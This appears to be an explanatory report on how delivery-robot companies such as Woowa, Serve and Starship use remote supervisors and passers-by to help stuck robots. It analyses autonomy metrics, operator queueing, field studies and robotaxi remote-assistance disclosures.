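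| Trigger | Serve | Starship | Coco | Kiwibot | Avride | Cartken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked path | Yields or reroutes; supervisor guides if it cannot get through | Goes around or waits; any stop notifies an assistant | Routes around mapped obstacles | Replans; may request a supervisor | General only | None found |
| Construction | Uses maps where available; supervisor gives guidance | General only | Stays on map for about a week | General only | General only | None found |
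| Crowds | Slows, yields or reroutes | Goes around or waits; any stop notifies an assistant | Plans around busy times and places | General only | General only | None found |
| Unfamiliar scene | Requests guidance | Called for help (2017 account) | None found | Requests a supervisor in some unusual cases | Cloud model brings in an assistant | None found |
| High curb or missing ramp | Logs missing ramps; no specific trigger found | Climbs curbs; any stop notifies an assistant | Routes around until the city repairs it | None found | None found | None found |
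| Snow, ice or flooding | Studies local conditions; no specific trigger found | May pause service | Routes around snowbanks and floods | None found | None found | None found |
| Stuck wheel | General only | Any stop notifies an assistant | None found | Engineers diagnose faulty movement | General only | None found |
| Tip-over | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
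| Impact | Supervisor reviews; incident team may retrieve robot | None found | Retrieved robot after one crash; no general rule found | Supervisor acts on an undefined "critical event" | None found | None found |
| Breakdown or damage | Worker repairs or returns robot, also for low battery | Worker collects robot | None found | Remote engineers and on-site support | None found | None found |
| Lifting or theft | Alarm, location tracking and communication | Siren; report to authorities | Remote watching, cameras and speaker | None found | None found | None found |
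| Deliberate blocking | None found | Any stop notifies an assistant | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Lost connection | Named as a risk; no procedure found | None found | None found | Service desk responds | None found | None found |

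## What operating figures show about how often people step in

Company statements give many reasons for a person to step in but don't show how often each one occurs. Three main kinds of operating figures come closer to showing this: the autonomy share, which is the part of the driving that robots complete without an intervention; the intervention rate, which is how often a person changes what a robot does; and the staffing ratio, which is the number of robots that one worker looks after. Woowa Brothers has published something on all three for its Baemin robots in Seoul. Serve and Starship have published much less, although each has built a fleet roughly a hundred times as large or more.

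### Baemin's robots in Seoul

Woowa released its latest results on 2 December 2026. Besides the 99.2 percent of distance driven autonomously, Lee reported that remote interventions per delivery had fallen to about one-eighth of their initial level. One operator could oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three. The service began in February 2025, so it was still in its second year, although the company describes the results as covering two years of commercial operation.

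According to 변 (2026), in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*, an operator at first had to watch two or three robots on screen continuously, but by April 2026 the number per operator had risen to at least ten. The same article puts the fleet at 20 robots working 14 hours a day. One operator can therefore cover more or less the whole service, and Woowa could hardly demonstrate a much higher ratio of robots to operators without buying more robots.

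Most of those 20 robots are probably idle at any given moment. The fleet drives a little over 7,000 km a month, which is about 233 km a day, or 17 km per operating hour. If we assume that a robot on a trip averages 4 km/h, including waits at crossings, only about four robots are out on trips at once. The number will be higher at dinner time and lower in mid-afternoon. This makes the fleet much easier to supervise than 20 robots in constant use.

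The two accounts of the release explain the higher ratio differently. Lee wrote that the company credited a change in its monitoring system, which now assigns operators a task only when a robot needs intervention. Previously, they had to watch every robot all the time. 변 connected the improvement to the rising autonomy share. Both explanations can be true, but the early ratio of two or three was probably low mainly because operators had to watch constantly. At launch, four robots together covered 56 km a month on their own, or about 2 km a day, which is too little to have kept operators busy with interventions.

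People almost certainly intervene more often in total now than at launch. Monthly autonomous distance has grown about 125-fold, while the average distance per order rose only 17 percent between March 2025 and October 2026. The number of deliveries must therefore have grown far more than eightfold, which outweighs the fall in interventions per delivery. Each Woowa delivery, however, needs much less help, and operators no longer spend their shifts watching robots that need none.

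Some of the fall behind the one-eighth figure may also come from the new monitoring system, which gives operators fewer opportunities to intervene. An operator who watches a robot continuously can correct small errors or take over out of unease. Operators who see a robot only when the system assigns them a task cannot do this, so the count would fall even if the robot drove no better. Woowa has not separated this effect from any improvement in driving.

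Delivery times suggest that much of the improvement is real. Over the same 19 months, the time from dispatch to customer pickup fell by 17 percent even though trips got longer, so each kilometre took about 29 percent less time. This would be unlikely if robots were standing stuck and unattended. Besides better software, a higher speed limit may also have shortened deliveries. 전 (2026), in *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*, reported in August that Woowa had introduced a lighter model. Korean certification rules limited the old one, which weighed more than 100 kg, to 10 km/h, while the new one is allowed to travel at up to 15 km/h.

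Woowa has also begun updating its navigation maps with data its robots collect on daily deliveries, including information on construction work and road conditions, much as Coco does with its obstacle map. Lee's report gives no estimate of how many interventions the updates prevent.

### 99.2 percent of what?

Woowa measures its autonomy share by distance. On a 2 km trip, 0.8 percent is 16 metres, about the width of one street. Many trips are probably shorter, since 2 km was the maximum ordering distance in August 2026, though Woowa has since extended it to about 2.5 km.

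Robots can average 16 metres of assisted travel per trip while needing very different amounts of help. The table below shows three invented patterns for a fleet that makes only 2 km trips. In all three, the robots cover 99.2 percent of the distance alone.

| Pattern of help | Trips completed without help | Interventions per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 m on every trip | 0% | 100 |
| 80 m on one trip in five | 80% | 20 |
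| 320 m on one trip in 20 | 95% | 5 |

A company with the first pattern could truthfully advertise 99.2 percent autonomy even though every delivery had needed human help. Woowa's number of interventions per delivery could show which pattern is closest, but the company published only that the number had fallen to one-eighth of its earlier level. That could mean a fall from eight interventions per delivery to one, or from one in every two deliveries to one in every 16.

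Measuring by time gives yet another result. Suppose a robot travels 2 km at 1.8 metres per second and gets stuck once. It waits a minute for an operator, who then spends a minute moving it 16 metres past the obstacle. The whole trip takes a little over 20 minutes. The robot covers 99.2 percent of the distance alone, but the operator works for about 5 percent of the trip, or about 10 percent if the robot's wait is included. A company deciding how many operators to hire needs the time figure, because operators are paid by the hour.

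Supervisors sometimes help by approving a move without steering the robot. Kim Byung-oh, who heads Woowa's robotics lab, told Lee that the company had "gradually transferred decisions once made by people to the system", but Woowa's headline figure measures distance rather than decisions. It is unclear whether the next few metres a robot travels after an approval count as autonomous.

The gap between the share of distance robots travel autonomously and the workload of their operators could widen soon. Lim (2026) reported in *Baemin's delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own* that Baemin was preparing to deliver to apartment doors in Seoul in 2027. A robot that needs help with an elevator button may occupy an operator for several minutes while barely moving. If the autonomous share of distance was already high, it would barely change even if the operators' workload doubled.

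An average over all distance can also hide streets where robots struggle. In October 2026, Woowa engineers told a company conference that about 82 percent of the video their robots had collected came from the busiest 10 percent of roads (류, 2026, *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증*). If distance followed the same split and the robots drove 99.9 percent of it alone on the busy roads, an overall share of 99.2 percent would mean they drove only about 96 percent alone on the other roads. The share of distance needing help would then be about 40 times as high on those roads as on the busy ones.

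The engineers have responded by prioritizing data from rarely used alleys and unexpected events, which raised the share of roads with driving data from 13.7 to 28.2 percent. They are also replacing separate programs for perception, route planning and control with a single model trained end to end on driving data. With the separate programs, they had to change individual functions to handle a new kind of situation, and each round of improvement and testing took three to four weeks.

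Kim said in an interview published in August that the robots already did about 99 percent of the driving themselves and that the company was still trying to reduce the last 1 percent (전, 2026, *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다*). The difference between "about 99" in August and 99.2 in December is too small to show a trend, since the first number is rounded.

Even in a careful test, the size of an improvement can depend on the unit used. *From Imitation to Alignment* presents FlowPilot, a sidewalk navigation model that its developers refined using human corrections. In real-world tests, the refined version cut the intervention rate by 40.0 percent and the normalised intervention rate by 52.1 percent. Both figures are valid, but a company that could choose its unit after the test would naturally prefer the larger one.

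### What Serve and Starship leave out

Serve evidently measures how autonomously its robots drive, but it does not publish the figures. On the company's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, transcribed in StatementDog's *Serve Robotics Inc (SERV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, chief financial officer Brian Read said that intervention rates had fallen meaningfully. He also said that robots drove a larger share of their miles autonomously in the last week of the quarter than in the first, but he gave no number for either claim. When an analyst asked whether a recent acquisition had improved average speed or the ratio of people to robots, management said it was too early to quantify the effect.

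Serve's best-known percentage is its delivery completion rate, which doesn't show how often people step in. NVIDIA's *Robotics and Edge AI* gives a rate of 99.8 percent for more than 100,000 deliveries since 2021. About 200 in every 100,000 deliveries therefore failed, but the other 99,800 may include some that needed human help, because a supervisor who rescues a stuck robot turns a likely failure into a completed delivery. More human help can therefore raise a completion rate while lowering an autonomy share.

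BTW Media made much the same objection in a July 2026 analysis of Serve's business. It said investors would need to know how often remote supervisors assist, how many robots each covers in each city and at peak times, and how many minutes they spend on completed and failed deliveries. Serve had disclosed none of this. BTW Media's argument was financial, but the same numbers would show how often Serve's robots run into trouble.

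Serve Robotics (2026) reported an average of 792 daily active robots for the second quarter of 2026, available for a combined 9,809 hours a day, or about 12 hours each. These figures include its indoor hospital robots. The company had deployed more than 2,000 robots by then, so a staffing ratio based on the whole fleet would greatly overstate how many working robots each supervisor oversees.

This also changes the rough estimate of one operations employee for every 11 robots at the end of 2025. BTW Media reports that an average of only 547 robots were active each day in the last quarter. With around 186 operations staff, that is about three active robots per employee. Neither figure is a supervision ratio, but the lower one suggests that Serve still needed many staff relative to the number of robots working.

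The newest claim about Serve concerns its Shared-Space Foundation Model, which replaces hand-written navigation rules with a single learned system that uses cameras and lidar. Serve bought Vayu Robotics in August 2025 to speed up its move to this kind of end-to-end learning (Serve Robotics, 2025). Citing a December 2026 announcement, Rojas reports that the model's early rollout cut supervisor interventions by a third overall and raised speeds by more than 50 percent in difficult, crowded places. Serve's own release of that announcement has not been found, so the starting rate, the number of robots and the unit used to count interventions remain unknown.

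A fall of "a third" could refer to interventions per kilometre or per hour, and the difference matters because the robots also got faster. If a robot drives 50 percent faster on a crowded street and its interventions per kilometre fall by a third, it still needs help just as often per hour, because it covers one and a half times the distance at two-thirds of the old rate. Its supervisor is just as busy, although the robot completes more deliveries. If interventions per hour fall by a third instead, the rate per kilometre falls by more than half. The effect would be smaller across the whole fleet, because the reported gain in speed applies only to difficult places.

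Starship claims to be more than 99 percent autonomous but does not say what the percentage measures. It could mean that people drive 20 metres of every 2 km trip, that they work for 36 seconds in every hour of driving, or that one delivery in a hundred needs any help at all. The last would be by far the most impressive. Starship also does not give its intervention rate, its definition of an intervention or its current staffing ratio.

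In 2016, Starship hoped that one worker would eventually look after 100 robots. The company now has more than 3,000 robots, according to 전, so about 30 people could supervise them all at that ratio. Starship has not said how close it has come. Coco's Rash mentioned ten robots per operator only as a future possibility. Woowa, which has by far the smallest fleet, reported 20 robots per operator, the highest figure any of these companies has given for actual practice.

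### One operator and twenty robots

The number of robots one operator can handle depends on how often the robots call and how long each call takes. No company publishes these figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. If 20 robots each send two help requests an hour, and the operator takes an average of one minute to deal with each, the operator receives 40 requests an hour and is busy for 40 minutes, or 67 percent of the time.

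This looks comfortable, with 20 minutes an hour to spare, but the requests do not arrive at even intervals. Sometimes three robots call within a minute, and then nothing happens for five. In the simplest standard model of a queue, in which both the arrivals and the handling times are random,

average wait = average handling time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share).

When the operator is busy two-thirds of the time, the average wait is 1 × 0.67 ÷ 0.33, or about two minutes, and roughly one request in eight waits longer than five minutes. If the robots call half as often, the operator is busy a third of the time and the average wait drops by three-quarters, to half a minute.

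The effect gets stronger as the operator approaches full occupation.

| Robots per operator | Busy share, 2 requests an hour | Average wait, 2 requests an hour | Average wait, 1 request an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 0.5 min | 0.2 min |
| 20 | 67% | 2 min | 0.5 min |
| 25 | 83% | 5 min | 0.7 min |
| 28 | 93% | 14 min | 0.9 min |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | 1 min |

The wait for help more than doubles when an operator goes from 20 robots to 25, and at 30 the operator can't keep up. Woowa went from two or three robots per operator to more than 20, which could only have worked if requests were infrequent, calls were short or many robots were idle. Its robots do seem to be idle for much of the day.

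The same arithmetic applies to Starship's old ambition of having one worker cover 100 robots. If a 99 percent autonomy share means that each robot needs a person for 1 percent of its time, 100 robots would keep one worker busy for the whole shift, and the queue would never clear. At 99.5 percent, the worker would be busy half the time, and with one-minute calls the average wait would be one minute. This half-point difference therefore determines whether one worker can cover 100 robots.

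Large fleets have an advantage because their operators can share a queue. Two operators who jointly cover 40 robots, with each robot making the same two requests an hour, are just as busy as one operator with 20. But the average wait is about 0.8 minutes, because a robot waits only when both operators are occupied. Serve and Starship could therefore in principle assign more robots to each operator than Woowa does, even if their robots are no better.

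Real waits will sometimes be shorter than these figures and sometimes longer. If every call took exactly one minute, the average wait for a single operator with 20 robots would halve. Waits are also slightly shorter because a robot that is already waiting does not send another request. But problems tend to cluster. A sudden downpour or a street festival can stop several robots at once, just when orders are highest, and the day's average is then a poor guide to waits in the worst half hour.

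### The pressure to call less often

Every request takes up both the operator's time and the robot's. If 20 robots each make two requests an hour, each robot loses about six minutes an hour to waiting and being helped. If each makes one request an hour, it loses a minute and a half. During that time, the food gets colder and the robot cannot start its next delivery.

The time saved would be large for a fleet like Serve's. If there were two one-minute requests in each of its 9,809 daily robot-hours, supervisors would spend about 327 hours a day answering them. Cutting that time by a third would save 109 hours a day, or nearly 14 eight-hour shifts. The request rate is again invented, and robots waiting for an order presumably need little help. But Serve is under real pressure to cut costs. In the second quarter of 2026, its cost of revenues was $12.0 million, against revenue of $3.2 million.

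A company can reduce requests for help in several ways, some safer than others. Better software can handle situations that used to need a person, and better maps keep robots away from obstacles. A company can also keep its robots off difficult streets or decline orders in bad weather, which loses business but adds no danger. The cheapest method is to change the threshold for calling, so that the robot proceeds on its own in cases where it used to request help.

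As an invented example, suppose that robots meet 1,000 ambiguous situations, 50 of which are dangerous. With a cautious threshold, the robots call for help in 400, including 48 of the dangerous ones. The company then raises the threshold so that they call in only 200, including 42 of the dangerous ones. Requests halve and the queue gets much shorter, but the robots now handle eight dangerous situations without calling, up from two. It is hard to raise the threshold without missing more dangerous situations unless the software also gets better at recognizing them.

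This change would appear in the published figures only as progress. When a robot fails to call for help that it needs, no intervention is counted, so the autonomy share rises. Most of the time nothing bad follows, because pedestrians step aside and drivers brake. A company would learn of the mistake only from a collision or a complaint, or by reviewing video it had no particular reason to check.

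Woowa's move away from constant watching could also make it easier to miss a robot's mistakes. An operator with two robots on screen could notice one misreading a scene even if it kept driving normally, but an operator with 20 sees a robot only after the system detects a problem and creates a task. Avride uses a separate AI model to look for unusual scenes, which is one way to make up for the lost attention. Woowa may do something similar, but the reports do not explain what makes its system assign a task.

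Fewer calls can make a fleet safer as well as cheaper to run, because removing trivial requests, which operators soon approve without much thought, leaves more time and attention for the rest. People are also bad at constantly watching a screen on which almost nothing happens, so it would be a mistake to treat Woowa's old system, with its two or three robots per person, as the safe standard for judging the new one.

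Whether a particular reduction is safe therefore depends on which calls disappear. Before changing the threshold on the street, a company can check this by running the new software alongside the old, recording each case in which only the old software would have called, and having people review a sample. It can also use simulation. According to 류, Woowa's engineers recreate situations that their robots met on real roads and test new software on them every day, before street trials that now take three days instead of five. They do this to check whether an update has fixed a known problem. The same simulations could show whether a robot that calls less often would fail to call when it needed help, but Woowa has not said that it uses them this way.

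Operators should help a robot that has stopped in a traffic lane or across a wheelchair ramp before any others in the queue. A robot stuck beside a hedge can wait two minutes with little harm. Serve applies this logic to impacts, which it handles through a separate, faster route. None of the three companies has published how long its robots wait for a person, on average or in urgent cases.

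## What field studies show about stuck robots and the people nearby

Someone on the sidewalk may free a stuck robot before its supervisor does. Company figures probably miss much of this help, because a stranger who pushes a robot out of a snowbank doesn't report it to the company. Academic researchers have looked for such help on streets and campuses, and in videos that passers-by posted online. They have seen strangers push robots, clear the way and press crossing buttons, but they have also seen thousands of people walk past.

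### When supervisors made every decision

In an early experiment, people alone decided when the robot needed help. Sorokin, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments*, sent a four-legged robot along 3.2 km of sidewalks and trails in Atlanta. It ran software that the researchers had trained in simulation, and supervisors watched it the whole time. They took over in three situations:

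- The robot came too close to people or was itself in danger, for instance just before a collision.
- It left the sidewalk and did not get back on its own.
- It had to cross a road, which the researchers had not yet trained it to do.

The road rule was a planned handover. The other two depended on the supervisor's judgment, so the robot never had to detect that it was in trouble. It averaged 31 metres between interventions on the worst of the six routes and 198 metres on the best. At those rates, a 2 km delivery would need about 10 to 65 interventions. Driveways were a common cause because the robot often turned into them, and its training data contained none.

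The software continually estimated how well the walk was likely to go, and this estimate might have served as a trigger for human help. It fell when the robot left the sidewalk, met a pedestrian or faced the glare of the sun. Sorokin and colleagues examined these drops afterwards but let the supervisors decide when to take over.

### What stopped the robots in 117 videos

By 2022, commercial robots were common enough for passers-by to film them in trouble. Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues found 612 such videos on TikTok in November 2022 for their 2024 paper, *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*. They removed duplicates, advertisements, staged scenes, heavily edited clips and some others, which left 117 videos of robots from Starship, Coco, Kiwibot and three other makers.

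In 14 cases, a robot could not go on by itself. The causes included a scooter in the way, a slope too steep to climb and a crossing button the robot could not press. In 13 of the 14, passers-by gave physical help that a remote supervisor watching through a camera could not. Seven people pushed the robot, and six pressed the button or moved an obstacle.

The 13 out of 14 figure is weak evidence of how often stuck robots get help. The researchers searched for "delivery robot" together with "lost" or "why", which favours robots in difficulty. People also tend to post encounters that make a good story, so videos of people walking past are less likely to appear. A robot that a supervisor frees within 20 seconds probably never appears on TikTok. At least 11 of the 13 helpers knew about the camera, including nine who were holding it.

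The videos are more useful for showing how people misread a stopped robot. One person filming assumed a robot had stopped because it had seen them, though nothing blocked its path. At an intersection, three of five drivers stopped for a robot that gave no sign that it was about to cross, and another driver reversed to make room for a robot. A robot waiting for its supervisor looks much like one waiting for traffic, so a stranger who tries to help may address the wrong problem.

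Yu and colleagues also saw people get in the way on purpose. Six stepped in front of a robot to test it, and one of them pretended to tie a shoelace. In eight more playful cases, people chased a robot, pretended to kick it or put a drink can on top. None of this happened to a robot that was already stuck. That may reflect sympathy, but people who bully robots also have good reason not to post evidence of it. The researchers note that field studies have observed bullying more often.

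People on the street are likely to be less kind to robots than the commenters under the videos were. Of 207 comments about helping robots, 204 were supportive, but 35 comments in the same collection threatened things like kicking a robot over or ramming it with a car. Neither group had to act on what they wrote.

### A hidden operator and a puddle

A staged trial can at least count the people who do nothing. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that several of the same researchers ran on a university campus. It was a Wizard of Oz study, in which hidden people operate a machine that appears to act by itself. The researchers built a white robot about the size of a commercial one, put an "on delivery" sign on it and drove it remotely up to a puddle full of leaves. The robot stopped there, as if its cameras could not interpret the reflections.

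A pair of lenses like binoculars then flipped open on the robot. Anyone who bent down to look saw a picture of the puddle, an explanation of the problem and a request for help. A second operator listened through a microphone and changed the text on the screen in reply.

Over 15.5 hours, passers-by helped 29 times, 12 times alone and 17 times in groups. In 23 cases they spoke to the robot, usually to tell it to keep going. Others cleared the leaves or pushed the robot forward. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the study's counts.

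| Place | Hours | People passing per minute | Cases of help | Cases per hour | People passing per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk at the edge of campus | 6.5 | 7.3 | 14 | 2.2 | about 200 |
| Main pedestrian path | 5.5 | 28.2 | 10 | 1.8 | about 930 |
| Courtyard | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5 | 1.4 | about 210 |

Roughly 13,200 people passed, or about 455 for every case of help. Help came on average once every 32 minutes, but the robot's actual wait at the puddle was shorter because that average includes the time the operator spent driving it back to the start after each encounter. The researchers also estimated foot traffic from only 15 minutes of video at each place. These limitations could hardly explain the difference between one helper in several hundred people and the 13 out of 14 in the TikTok videos.

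The robot got no more help per hour on the busiest path than at the campus edge, even though the path had about four to six times the foot traffic of the other places. Most people on the path were on their way somewhere, and many did not notice the robot.

The researchers interviewed 21 people who noticed the robot but left without helping. Nine had not realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it needed help but chose not to get involved. Five of them said the robot was somebody else's property, three felt unqualified to step in, and one assumed that the waving flag on top was meant to summon university staff. These reasons are sensible, and a real company's logo on the robot would probably strengthen them.

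Because the researchers decided when the robot was uncertain, the trial could not test whether a robot's own software would detect uncertainty. The puddle was also always safe to drive through, so anyone who said "keep going" was right. It is still unknown how often strangers would give a robot bad advice.

### Snow in Tallinn

In Estonia, Starship's robots got stuck in heavy snow, and videos of them spread widely in 2021. Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022), in *With a Little Help of Humans*, studied the people who freed them. They combined street observation with notes on their own encounters and an analysis of what people wrote online. Some passers-by gave the robots a gentle push without being asked. *Walking with Robots* (2026), which reviews this work, links the help to the robots' cute appearance. People also helped robots during a pilot in Pittsburgh, according to a similar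 study described in Yu and colleagues' review of earlier research.

This exploratory work shows that strangers free stuck robots without being asked, but it doesn't report how often. The robots were also still fairly new to the city, and people who enjoy pushing them free at first may find it a chore after several winters.

In another case from Tallinn, described in Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn*, police came across a robot stuck in snow at a crosswalk and said that no pedestrian had helped it. The robot came free just as an officer got out to help, and the police stopped traffic while it crossed. An onlooker could not have told whether a supervisor was driving the robot by then or its own software had kept trying until the wheels gripped.

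People also disagree about how to view this help. *Inconsequential Encounters* (Dobrosovestnova, 2025), a thesis on Starship's robots in Tallinn, found that it can look like care, work or an unnecessary dependency. There is some reason to call it work, since a company that relies on pedestrians to dig out its robots avoids paying someone to do it.

### Crowded streets in Seoul

Following a robot for a whole day shows its ordinary difficulties better than a video clip does. In *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) followed robots this way for a week at each of two sites in Seoul, where different companies had run them for more than a year. One site was a busy central district with about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, and the other was a newer, calmer district of offices and apartments on the edge of the city.

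At both sites, people gave way to the robots, which rarely moved aside for anyone. When someone blocked the path, the robot sounded a car horn or played a recorded request to pass. It stopped and honked often at lunchtime but ran smoothly outside peak hours. Pedestrians therefore resolved many stops that might otherwise have needed a supervisor, although most probably did not think of stepping aside as helping a robot.

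The robots did not sound their horns when the obstacle was a banner, a delivery box, a dog or another robot. This is an odd gap in the design, because a pedestrian will usually move without a horn, while a box stays there until somebody moves it, which a passer-by could do in seconds. The horn may depend on the software recognising a person, or the companies may not want their robots to prompt strangers to handle other people's property.

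Human help was also nearby but easy to miss. In the central district, a company employee monitored the robots from a distance. Cheon and Shin saw one operator slip into a shop to avoid being seen by an arriving customer. A researcher who watched only the handover of the food could have thought the robot was unattended.

The two researchers wrote mainly to explain their method and describe their findings as partial. They do not report how many trips they followed, how often a robot got stuck or how long it waited. Walking along with robots could produce those figures, because researchers also observe the trips on which nothing goes wrong. If they also had the company's logs, they could see which stops led to a help request and which ended because someone moved a box.

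### Robots that ask strangers

If people walk past a stuck robot because they do not realise it needs help, the robot could signal for it. Warehouse Automation's *Who Comes to the Rescue of Stranded Robots?*, a newspaper story that seems to date from 2019, describes how Starship tested this. Company researchers placed robots in public as if they were stuck, then hid in nearby restaurants and offices to watch. People helped more often when the robots made audible signals.

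The story gives no figure for how much more often. At the time, Starship chose a human-sounding voice that greeted customers but did not call for help. The company seems to have changed its mind later. One model in the TikTok videos asked passers-by for help and thanked them afterwards, and Starship's was the only robot that Yu and colleagues listed as able to speak. All eight people the robot thanked answered it. A few commenters thought it should have said "please".

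Later experiments suggest that noise alone is not enough to get people to help. In the puddle trial, the researchers first added a moving flag to the robot and then a two-note beep. The beep made more people look up, but cases of help on the main path rose from four in 2.5 hours to six in 3 hours, too few to show an effect. Three people thought the beep was warning them not to bump into the robot. In another experiment, cited in the TikTok study, a robot that moved expressively received much more help than one that beeped or stayed silent.

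These results are compatible with Starship's if people need to understand the signal as well as hear it. A robot that speaks can say what the problem is. Yu and colleagues cite an older study in which a robot asked people for directions aloud and got an answer in 36 of the about 100 conversations it started. That is far better than one case of help per 455 passers-by, but the two figures measure different things, because the first leaves out anyone who never stopped to talk. Speech can also seem pushy, and on a noisy street nobody may hear it.

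Serve's prototype Maggie, which the company showed in 2026, goes further by holding a conversation. In a promotional video described in Axios' *Robots learn to ask humans for help*, Maggie asks a pedestrian at a busy crosswalk to push the button, then thanks them, and the two cross together. Kashani told Axios that Serve had "solved the final pieces of the puzzle" for fitting robots into society. A promotional video of one prototype cannot support that claim, but it does show that Serve now designs for robots to get help from passers-by.

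Maggie relies on T-Mobile's network for some of the computing behind its speech. If the connection drops, the robot could lose both contact with its supervisor and the ability to converse, just when a stranger's help would be most useful. Storing a few recorded sentences on the robot would be a simple precaution.

### When a passer-by can replace a supervisor

Pressing a crossing button is the easiest kind of help for a pedestrian to give. It takes a second, and a mistake does no harm because the robot still has to wait for the signal and check the road. A remote supervisor cannot press the button, so the pedestrian is doing a job that would otherwise require a field worker or a direct connection to the traffic lights.

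When a robot is stuck in snow or its wheels are stuck, a push from a passerby can save the company a field retrieval if the robot is light enough. According to Warehouse Automation's story, a student at Berkeley lifted a Kiwibot out of a muddy plant bed by herself. At George Mason University, it took two people to get a Starship robot out of the mud. Serve's robot is much heavier and unsafe for one person to lift, and lifting Starship's sets off its siren. A passerby also cannot tell whether the wheel motor is damaged, so a supervisor should still check that the robot is fit to continue before it drives off.

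When a robot is waiting to cross a street, a pedestrian at the curb has one advantage over the supervisor, which is being able to look around a parked van that blocks the robot's cameras. But the robot cannot tell whether that person has looked properly, is a child, or is joking. It could reasonably check the road again when someone waves it on, without treating the wave as permission to cross. In the TikTok videos, 11 people tried to direct robots by voice or gesture, and Yu and colleagues warn that guiding a waiting robot at an intersection may increase the risk of an accident. In 2022, bystanders who presumably also meant well waved a Serve robot through police tape.

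The puddle falls somewhere in between, since wrong advice would probably do no more than get the robot's wheels wet. For anything riskier, Yu and colleagues say a company would need some oversight of what bystanders tell its robots. If a supervisor provides that oversight, the company loses much of the saving.

It is also unclear who is liable if a bystander's help causes harm. *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments* (Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-year study of Starship's robots in Stockholm, the first fleet in Sweden to run without people accompanying it. The owner and operator are liable for the fleet, but participants were unsure about the liability of third parties, for example when an illegally placed shop sign blocks a robot or leads to a collision. A pedestrian who pushes a robot into a cyclist's path would raise a similar question. The project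 has published its design and early lessons, but no results yet on stuck robots.

The last limit is simply that there may be nobody around. If people pass at a steady rate and each is equally likely to help,

average wait = 1 ÷ (people passing per hour × chance that each one helps).

The table uses three chances. The lowest, 1 in 200, is roughly the rate at the two quieter places in the puddle trial. The middle value, 1 in 20, is invented. The highest, 1 in 3, is close to the share of conversations that ended with directions.

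| People passing per hour | 1 in 200 helps | 1 in 20 helps | 1 in 3 helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40 min | 4 min | 36 s |
| 60 | 3 h 20 min | 20 min | 3 min |
| 10 | 20 h | 2 h | 18 min |
| 2 | 100 h | 10 h | 1 h 30 min |

A robot that asks clearly on a busy shopping street might get help from a passer-by sooner than from a supervisor handling 20 robots. On a residential street late in the evening, even a persuasive robot could wait over an hour. The formula is too optimistic for dense crowds, as the main campus path showed, and it assumes that whoever stops is able to help. A company can therefore treat help from passers-by as a bonus, but it still needs enough supervisors and field workers for streets where nobody stops.

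### A direct line to the operator

A stuck robot may also block someone who is unable to push it aside. For *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users. Earlier cases had already shown the danger, including a Pittsburgh wheelchair user's complaint about a robot blocking a curb ramp. The participants worried that they would have to leave the sidewalk to get around a robot and then be unable to get back up.

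All 15 participants stressed that robots must handle technical failures safely. Two of them, a woman who walks with two canes and a woman who uses a manual wheelchair, wanted a way to contact the robot's operator directly. If no operator was immediately available, they said, the robot should give people nearby clear instructions, including how to disable it temporarily and move it out of the way. Another participant suggested an emergency button that would make a blocked robot move itself to a safer place.

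This lets the person, rather than the robot, decide when to call for help, even if the robot has stopped in the middle of a ramp and its software has detected no problem. The customer service number on Serve's robots partly provides this. But phoning a service desk may be slow for somebody stranded in the road, and a person with limited use of their hands may find it hard to dial. A button that opened a voice channel to the supervisor already overseeing that robot would be quicker.

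Han and colleagues held the interviews over video, using pictures and clips of robots as prompts, and did not test such a line on a street. Two requests out of 15 do not show how many disabled pedestrians would use one. It would add calls to the supervisors' queue, some of them from pranksters, but a call from someone who cannot get past should go near the front.

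## How the triggers compare with those of robotaxis

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, also request help from remote staff when their software can't confidently choose what to do. They are much heavier than delivery robots and block a lane of traffic when they stop. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies the same questions about remote help: Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, Nuro, May Mobility and the truck developer Aurora. In their answers, the companies explained the triggers in more detail than most delivery robot companies have.

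### When robotaxis ask, and who answers

Waymo, which had about 3,000 cars in six US cities at the time, told the senator that its software requests help in ambiguous situations where more context might be useful. Waymo added that the car may send a request even when it could confidently go on. The car keeps driving while it waits and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. It can use or reject any answer it receives.

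Most of the other companies also limit their staff to remote guidance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck might request human judgment. Motional's letter describes a car that stops safely, sends staff its proposed plan and waits for them to approve it or suggest another. In each case the vehicle's software carries out the move and can reject it.

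Tesla goes further by letting staff drive a car directly as a last resort, according to its letter of 26 March. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Seven weeks earlier, a Tesla vice president had told a Senate hearing that the controls for going, stopping and steering "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", according to *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (Tangermann, 2026). He was answering a concern about security, but his statement is hard to reconcile with the letter.

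Waymo has a much narrower tool of this kind. A specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide do use remote driving in China.

Only Waymo gave a staffing figure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, about twice as many vehicles per person as Woowa reports for its robots. There were about 34 rides per agent-hour, so agents could have spent an average of at most 1.8 minutes on each ride.

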